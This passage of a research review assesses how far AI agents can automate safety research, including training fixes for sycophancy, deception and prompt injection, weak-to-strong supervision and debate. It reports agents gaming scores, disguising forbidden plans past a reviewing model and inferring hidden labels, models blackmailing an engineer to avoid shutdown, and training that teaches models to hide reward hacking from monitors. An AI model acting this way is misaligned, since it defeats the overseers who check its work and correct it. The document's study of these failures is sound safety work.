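| AI control (safety) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 | 6.35 | 4.82 |
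| Interpretability (safety) | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 | 4.50 | 6.70 |
| Scalable oversight (safety) | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 | 5.12 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory (safety) | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 | 5.13 | 1.60 |
| **Safety average** | 3.43 | 8.07 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 4.03 |
| **Capabilities average** | 7.50 | 4.45 | 6.45 | 6.02 | 7.27 |

Agent scaffolding ranks first because it scores fairly well on every criterion: engineers can see whether it works, it needs only moderate compute, and it makes money. Alignment theory ranks last. Pretraining is the only capabilities area that ranks below some of the safety areas, because its experiments need so much compute.

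### Which factors decide the result

Without feedback quality, the gap between safety and capabilities research shrinks from 1.24 points to 0.08. In that sense, the difficulty of checking results explains almost the whole gap. The remaining gap is small, though, because the other factors happen to nearly cancel out. Insight, data, scheming and economic incentive together add 1.10 points to the lead of capabilities research, and the lower compute needs of safety research take away 1.05.

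Removing the compute factor widens the gap from 1.24 to 3.23 points. Safety research stays close in this model only because it needs so little compute, and that advantage may matter less at a rich company. If a company can buy all the compute it needs, as Anthropic perhaps can, compute should count for less when comparing its research areas. Halving the weight of compute widens the gap to 2.07 points.

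Scheming affects the result much less. Safety areas score between 1 and 2 on this factor, since a scheming AI would have most reason to sabotage the research that could expose it. But the factor has a weight of only 0.4, and capabilities research still leads by 0.94 without it.

The weighted average overrates alignment theory. Of its 4.04 points, 2.91 come from its perfect score on compute. Theorists don't need many chips, but that can't make up for lacking a good way to tell whether they are making progress. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the factors instead of adding them, lowers the total more when one score is very low. With it, alignment theory scores 2.7 and agent scaffolding stays almost unchanged at 7.3. This seems closer to how research works, because a project that fails at one necessary step doesn't succeed by being excellent at the others.

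The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much better measurement could help a safety agenda. If researchers built tests that raised AI control's feedback score from 4.38 to 7.50, the capabilities average, its total score would rise from 5.78 to 6.69, above data generation and post-training. The forecaster recommends this kind of work, including more model organisms and simulated environments. But the feedback score measures only how easily people can see success on the chosen test, so a team could raise it by choosing a metric that is easy to measure but has little to do with safety.

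### What the scores leave out

The forecaster spent about a week on the model and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. Scores such as 7.62 are less precise than they look, because they combine one person's impressions with those of three chatbots, on the kind of abstract scale that worked badly in the trial interview. A difference as small as the 0.15 points between dangerous capability evaluations and AI control probably means nothing. The difference between scaffolding and theory is large enough to remain even if the scores are off by a good deal.

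The forecast gives the order in which AI will speed up the ten areas, but not when or by how much. A total score of 6.45 against 5.21 doesn't mean that capabilities research will go 24% faster. One new AI ability could also speed up all ten areas almost at once, and then the order would matter little.

The model doesn't account for how parallelizable the work is. Doing so would probably lower the score for alignment theory further and raise the scores for areas in which agents can run many separate tests. The model also leaves out the effects of partial automation, researchers moving between areas, and delays when research has to wait for people. These delays could be the most serious omission for safety work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on what institutions can do, and less on how intelligent AI models are. It rejects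 the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. That assumption has led some forecasters to expect most of the work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

When deciding what work to give agents, it makes sense to score each task on the list instead of whole areas. "Alignment theory" includes both proving a stated lemma, which is fairly easy to check, and deciding whether the lemma is relevant to real AI systems. An average score for the two tasks is not much use for assigning them.

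### A ranking with a different order

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ranks scalable oversight first and interpretability second among ten fields. But the January forecast ranks them fourth and third among five safety areas. The May ranking uses only two factors, feedback quality and economic incentive, each scored out of five.

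| Field | Place in May | May: feedback, incentive (out of 5) | January: feedback, incentive (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 1 | 3, 5 | 3.88, 4.00 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5, 4 | 3.88, 3.88 |
| AI control | 3 | 3, 4 | 4.38, 4.62 |
| Evaluations | 6 | 2, 4 | 3.62, 5.38 |
| Alignment theory | 9 | 1, 2 | 1.38, 1.88 |

The choice of factors explains only part of the disagreement. With only the January scores for feedback and incentive, weighted equally, AI control and dangerous capability evaluations tie for first at 4.50, while scalable oversight gets 3.94 and interpretability 3.88. So the two forecasts must also differ in their assessments of the fields themselves.

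Scores for interpretability differ most on how easily results can be checked. The May post gives interpretability full marks here because researchers can change a model's internal numbers and see whether its output changes as expected. This makes it easy to test a tool for steering a model. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation of the model is complete, so someone with that task in mind would give a lower score.

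For scalable oversight, the largest difference is in economic incentive. The May post gives it five out of five because better oversight would let companies automate the other fields. For the same reason, the post ranks scalable oversight first, even though interpretability scores nine points to its eight. The writer admits that the argument may be circular, since companies might need good scalable oversight before they can automate research on it.

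The forecasts also cover different outcomes. The May post is about which fields could run from start to finish with few or no people, assuming an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning. The January forecast is about a tenfold speedup, which a field could reach with people still making many of the decisions. For someone assigning work to agents today, the January forecast is more relevant, as are factors such as engineering and task length that the May post leaves out.

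One reader of the May post argues that models already have enough technical knowledge of each field and lack only a general ability to do exploratory research. Once they have it, the reader expects all the fields to be automated at about the same time. The post's writer agrees that the other fields would soon follow the first, but expects models to learn some research tasks, such as implementation and review, before others. Fields that consist mostly of those tasks would still have a head start.

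## Safety training: optimising against safety benchmarks

Safety training is the safety work that most resembles capabilities research. Developers who want a model to be less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear) can choose a sycophancy benchmark, try a training method, check whether the score improved, and repeat. Agents can run this loop much as they do when they make code faster. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's rules) with very little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then ran the loop on ten kinds of failure as part of Anthropic's fellowship program.

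### How the agents searched for training methods

For each failure, four agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before it had any results, so that it couldn't adjust its reasoning to fit them. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and rejected it if it broke the rules. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one high-end AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

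The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or use text written by Claude or any other stronger model. Without the second rule, an agent could fix a small model by making it imitate Claude, which would not help align a model more capable than Claude. The scoring program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

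The agents' target was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. For a single benchmark with a perfect score of 1, this is:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or half, of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure was tested on three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which falls to zero if one of them doesn't improve. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been 36%.

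| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimized | Held-out test | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% | 2 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ science questions | 39% | 2 times |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact (several versions) | SummEdits | 40% | 2.7 times |
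| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (power and harm), InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench cases on EU privacy law | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people | 60% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two attacks) | StrongREJECT | 67% | 1.8 times |
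| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two attacks) | InjecAgent | 79% | 2 times |
| Deception | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Reward hacking | Tests with exploitable rewards, tampering with a grading rubric | MACHIAVELLI (reward against ethics) | 96% | 2 times |

### Did the fixes work elsewhere?

For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Some of these tests were much more demanding than others. The prompt injection test put the model in a new setting, where it used tools as an agent, but the power seeking test only added new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising against.

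Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the held-out test and applied it to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains persisted, but even the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The held-out test had helped to pick the method, so Petri was the more independent check. In Petri, an AI model invents adversarial conversations and an AI judge scores the worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure, but sometimes by much less than on the benchmarks. On prompt injection, the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86% of the gap to a perfect 1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, closing 28% of the gap, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

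A longer search may not help much either. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well under Petri as the winner. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5, so nearly all the improvement came before the agents reached the top half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to be sure of the pattern.

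Anthropic's claim in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities is too strong. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the fix for reward hacking lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. The fixes passed the capability tests because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

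### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

This is a weak comparison. The people submitted written methods without ever seeing a score, while the agents could learn from more than 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong study was fairer in this respect, since it gave two researchers seven days to iterate. The 85% is also an average of Claude's best results over several runs, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, good and bad. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal probably closed between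 60% and 70% of the gap. It also worked in basically the same way as Claude's, by training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. Finally, the best of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Chen and colleagues interpret the result as supporting a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

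A second experiment shows more about what people add. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. So once the benchmarks are fixed, the agents don't seem to need an experienced researcher to choose their direction. But they do rely on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. By the test in the previous section, this work is labor-limited.

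### Cheating

After the runs, an AI monitor read all 1,601 agent transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model (some transcripts fall into more than one group). Only one of these attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

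The true number could be higher, since the count includes only the attempts the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

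### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early version of Opus 4.8

In the main study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones, but if agents are ever to align their successors, a weaker model will have to repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. The difference in capability was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158.

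Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once and could only create training data, not invent new training methods. The rules excluded any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognize more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

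That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the gap is larger than the two Petri scores suggest, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly here, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The full training also had to cover much more than these ten failures, so Anthropic's estimate that the winning solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is weak evidence of how efficiently a whole model could be aligned. The early checkpoint that Sonnet 5 started from had also already had some alignment training.

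### How a better score can mislead

The simplest problem is that a fix may work only on the benchmark it was optimised for. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap there. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse (−12%). Three teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. All three raised their score on it, but the average change on tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

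A model can also look safer by refusing more. In two week-long runs on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on ten failures together, and a check rejected any model that refused more harmless requests than before. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the best model to pass the check scored 21.6 for safety. Without the check, the winner would have been a model that scored 48.0 but refused more harmless requests. Every model that scored between these two also failed the check. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the winner passed by 0.001 points, well within the measurement noise.

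Even a fix that doesn't rely on refusals may work in fewer situations than its score suggests. In 2025, Anthropic found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by first training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

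But this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

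Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked better. This advice data was one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of dilemmas and looked much less like the blackmail tests, but it improved scores on those tests just as much and did better on the audit. An agent that saw only the blackmail scores would have had no safety reason to prefer the advice data. Agents might well have thought of it, but they could have recognized that it was better only if someone had included a second, quite different test.

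Training sometimes teaches a model to hide the behavior that developers are measuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

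If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 that went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, including about 46 that went unmentioned. A safety agent asked to reduce how often a model talks about hacking would have reported this as a 61% improvement. The monitor that caught the 39 cheating attempts also read the agents' reasoning, so similar pressure on Claude could make that monitor less reliable.

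### What to hand over, and which checks to require

A team that has several independent tests for a known failure can hand the whole search for a fix to agents, including the literature review, the code and the training runs. This is roughly AL4 on the scale in the first section. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use at Chen and colleagues' rate, plus the chips. People still have to choose the failure, set the rules and make sure the tests measure what they should. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it.

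Agents can't optimise against a failure that nobody has a test for, and such failures keep turning up. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each round of the optimisation loop slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

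Before using a fix that agents have found, a team should ask for the following:

- Results on a test from a different source and in a different format, which neither the agents nor the people choosing the winner have used. If the team used its held-out test to pick the winner, it needs another one.
- An open-ended audit with new scenarios. If the agents optimized an audit tool, as Sonnet 5 did, the final audit should use a different one.
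- Several training runs of the winning method with different random seeds, to make sure that its score wasn't luck.
- Rates of refusing harmless requests and of recognizing tests, compared with the same model before the fix.
- Capability tests large enough to detect a loss that would matter. Detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 takes about sixteen times as many questions, so around 3,200 instead of 200.
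- Measurements of what the model does as well as what it writes in its reasoning, and confirmation that no part of the training penalized the reasoning.
- A repeat of the safety tests on the finished model. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through afterwards.

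## Scalable oversight: from weak-to-strong experiments to debate

People train AI models by judging their work, but this stops being useful once the judges can't tell good work from bad. A model might soon write millions of lines of code for a company that are too complicated for its engineers to follow. If the engineers reward whatever looks right to them, the model learns to write code that looks right, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight researchers want to supervise such a system reliably. Work on part of their agenda can be scored numerically, and AI agents have beaten people there by a wide margin. But debate and other methods for improving human judgment have no such score on the tasks where people need them most.

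### Scoring a student that outgrows its teacher

In weak-to-strong experiments, the weak model that stands in for people labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, writes as:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that copies all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

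PGR suits agents because a program can calculate it without human judgment. But it is an average, so it doesn't show where the remaining mistakes are. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. A few errors the supervisor can't notice may be worse for oversight than many it can notice.

### Nine agents against two researchers

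In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which agents worked on this problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. With models this small, each training run took less than two hours. The student had to answer questions with two possible answers, drawn from three datasets: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program solves a coding problem.

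Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could not see the correct labels, so they submitted their students' predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

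The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had much more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for a researcher. The agents therefore achieved far more for similar money, though this leaves out the human labor of building the datasets and the scoring server. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly optimizing against the test questions, and 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

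Wen and colleagues give details of five of the agents' methods. Even the weakest scored well above 0.23.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a pattern inside the strong model that seems to track the truth, trusts labels that agree with it, then rewards answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right | 0.78 |
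| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher is surest of, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Gives less weight to labels that the strong model finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

EM posterior matters most for what came later, because Anthropic tried it on one of its own models. It works like this:

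1. The strong model, before any training, compares the two replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference is the first guess.
2. For each pair of replies, the method records how confident the teacher is, how strong and how stable the strong model's preference is, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of that kind.
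4. It combines the first guess with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, to get the probability that each reply is the better one.
5. The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions give a better estimate of the teacher's error rate, and the method goes through the cycle again.

For example, suppose the strong model's first guess gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the chance for A falls to about 21%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, it falls to 61%, so the strong model still favors A. The method therefore needs a strong model whose guesses are somewhat accurate before training.

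### Organizing the team

People gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction. The study describes these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels. A second team of nine agents got no directions. According to Anthropic, it improved more slowly and ended at almost triple the human score, which works out to a little under 0.69.

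The undirected team did worse because its agents converged on the same ideas. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and used Shannon entropy to measure how widely the agents spread across them. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of about 3.2 bits, and nine in one family would have zero. Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

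People seem to have contributed variety here more than expertise. Consistent with this, the agents in Chen and colleagues' later study did about as well without experienced researchers' ideas as with them. A program that assigns directions at random might be enough, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one.

More detailed guidance did harm. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of idea, plan, code and full experiment did worse than agents with no set workflow. When an idea depended on a doubtful assumption, agents following the sequence ran the full experiment too soon, while agents without one would first run a small test of the assumption. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but many of them sounded principled and didn't work, and too many were about self-training again.

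They also argue against choosing ideas by evolutionary search, which keeps or drops an idea according to its score. If a training run fails because of one bad setting, the search may abandon a whole line of research, whereas an agent can read the logs, fix the setting and try again. Agents made the best use of one another's findings when each had a full local copy to browse, because they came across results they wouldn't have known to search for. These lessons come from preliminary runs, and Wen and colleagues didn't confirm them at full scale.

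### Cheating, and methods that didn't transfer

The agents often tried to raise the score without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Some tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels from the server's scores, or ran the programs the student was supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked known tricks, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

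Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But a common safeguard, testing on questions that are harder or from a different source, failed on math and coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those questions, presumably because they had the same patterns. The agents therefore did their main search on the chat data, where cheating was harder.

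Legitimate methods didn't always transfer either. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat data and applied them to math and code, changing only their settings. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math, but on code it left the student worse than its teacher. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code than for math.

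Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data on which replies people found more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues' technical report, the method was EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' best method, but the study did not test the method that scored 0.97 in production.

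EM posterior failed on Sonnet 4 at its first step because the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, by making the model choose A or B without reasoning first. They may be right, and one failed attempt with one method doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models, but they don't report a successful attempt on one.

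Using a small student may also have biased the search toward the wrong ideas. Methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small student, although they might work on a more capable model. A team that wants to use the results should let its agents search on several datasets, give them no access to at least one other dataset, and try the leading methods on a larger model early.

### Debate

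Weak-to-strong methods get as much as possible from a supervisor's flawed judgments, while debate is meant to improve the judgments themselves. In a debate, one AI system proposes an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a weaker judge decides. The judge may recognize a flaw it could not have found alone when a capable opponent points it out.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on math problems at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as both solver and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers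 but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks posing as the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of 4.7 points, or 45% of the gap. This gap is measured from the run without a critic, so the 45% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.97.

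Debate worked only after people had adjusted the rules. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will by default learn to fool the judge without such limits. Even with limits, critics facing a weaker judge made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. So it is unclear whether debate training reduces reward hacking in general.

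Agents could probably do much of this work on math problems now, by varying the word limit, the judge and the number of rounds and scoring each version against the known answers. The experiments are worth running because even basic design questions have no general answer yet. For example, a rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that rebuttals made no measurable difference.

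However, people need debate for tasks without an answer key, such as summarizing a long record of an agent's actions or judging open-ended research. On those tasks, a research agent would see only the judge's reward. In the run without a critic, that reward rose as the model got worse, so an agent relying on it would have reported progress.

### Sparse rewards and similar judges

Africa calls debate a hard reinforcement learning problem because each turn depends on the earlier ones and the reward is sparse and flawed. The reward is sparse because each debate produces only one verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' version with a rebuttal, the solver's rebuttal got the same reward as its solution, so rewarding a correct solution would also reinforce a bluff in the rebuttal.

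The reward is flawed because the judge makes mistakes and can be hard to persuade of the truth. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's juries were too correlated.

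Taking more samples can still reduce random noise, but it also makes experiments harder to interpret. Jacob Pfau, who works on scalable oversight at the nonprofit Resolution, followed up an experiment in which researchers generated several critiques and used the most damaging one. He found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several critiques, and that choosing the strongest critique added little in most settings. An agent that saw only the better score could easily credit the adversarial argument for a gain that came from averaging, so someone has to think of a comparison that separates the two effects.

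It is also hard to know where debate will help. Elasky and colleagues tried it with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat this as a hypothesis.

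A team could check for both conditions before relying on debate, but it can check the first only on problems with known answers. Experiments with AI judges may not predict how well human judges would do, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found mixed results for weaker AI judges.

### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

Decomposition divides a judgment that is too hard for people into parts they can check. For example, to decide whether a new model is scheming, people might have to judge how relevant one experiment on a model organism is to that model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may disagree about this part too, whereas existing methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Decomposition still helps if every part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment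 research. People also have to combine the answers, which is difficult if several depend on the same assumption.

Agents could propose thousands of ways to split a question, but they would need to be able to tell which is best. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on questions that are hard for the supervisor but have known answers. Some could be tasks that only experts can judge. Others could come from research finished after the agent's training data ends, so the agent doesn't know the results. With enough such questions, agents could search for better ways to split questions much as they searched for weak-to-strong methods. For a team with plenty of agents, building these test sets may be a better use of people's time than inventing more decompositions by hand.

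Resolution, which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026, hopes theory can provide some of the missing feedback. It plans to have agents alternate between mathematics and experiments, since a false result is less likely to pass both checks. In debate, for example, theory might show whether practical training can reach the outcome in which honest arguments win. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Even with this funding, Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time.

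### Could weak-to-strong methods open up the rest?

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because success might help automate other research. If agents found methods that worked across many domains, the company could use those methods to train agents for tasks without a score, such as planning a research project. The agents would learn from people's imperfect judgments to do better than the people teaching them. Carlsmith argues more broadly that automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving scalable oversight, which would help automate the rest of alignment research.

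So far there is little evidence that the agents' methods are general enough. The best one lost about half its PGR on code, and EM posterior had no clear effect on Sonnet 4. Even with a much better method, researchers would still need to find out whether it had worked. All three numbers in the PGR formula depend on correct answers, so nobody could calculate the PGR on a task that has none. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can't directly measure generalization on tasks they can't evaluate.

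The mistakes may also differ in kind. EM posterior corrects a teacher's labels by comparing them with the strong model's predictions. If people systematically misjudge which research plans are promising, a model that learned from human writing may have the same bias. Its predictions would then agree with the human labels, and the method would probably assign more confidence to the wrong answer.

Better weak-to-strong methods could therefore still improve training on such tasks, but people would have to trust much of the improvement without being able to check it. To test how much trust is reasonable, researchers could take a method that agents developed on chat, math and code and, without changing it further, have non-experts use it to train a model on questions that only experts can answer. If the model answered nearly as well as the experts, that would be some reason to rely on the method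 for tasks slightly beyond what experts can check.

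## Model organisms, evaluations and red teaming

Scalable oversight is hard to automate largely because the tasks that matter most have no known correct answers to check against. Researchers who build a model organism do know the correct answer, because they choose which flaw to plant. Building model organisms, running evaluations and red teaming are all mostly engineering and split easily into separate runs, so agents can produce a lot of output. The usefulness of that output depends on how easily someone can tell good results from bad ones.

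### Building a flawed model

When a flaw arises in ordinary training, researchers often don't know exactly what is wrong with the model, and they struggle to rule out other explanations for its behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives both problems as reasons to study deliberately planted flaws instead.

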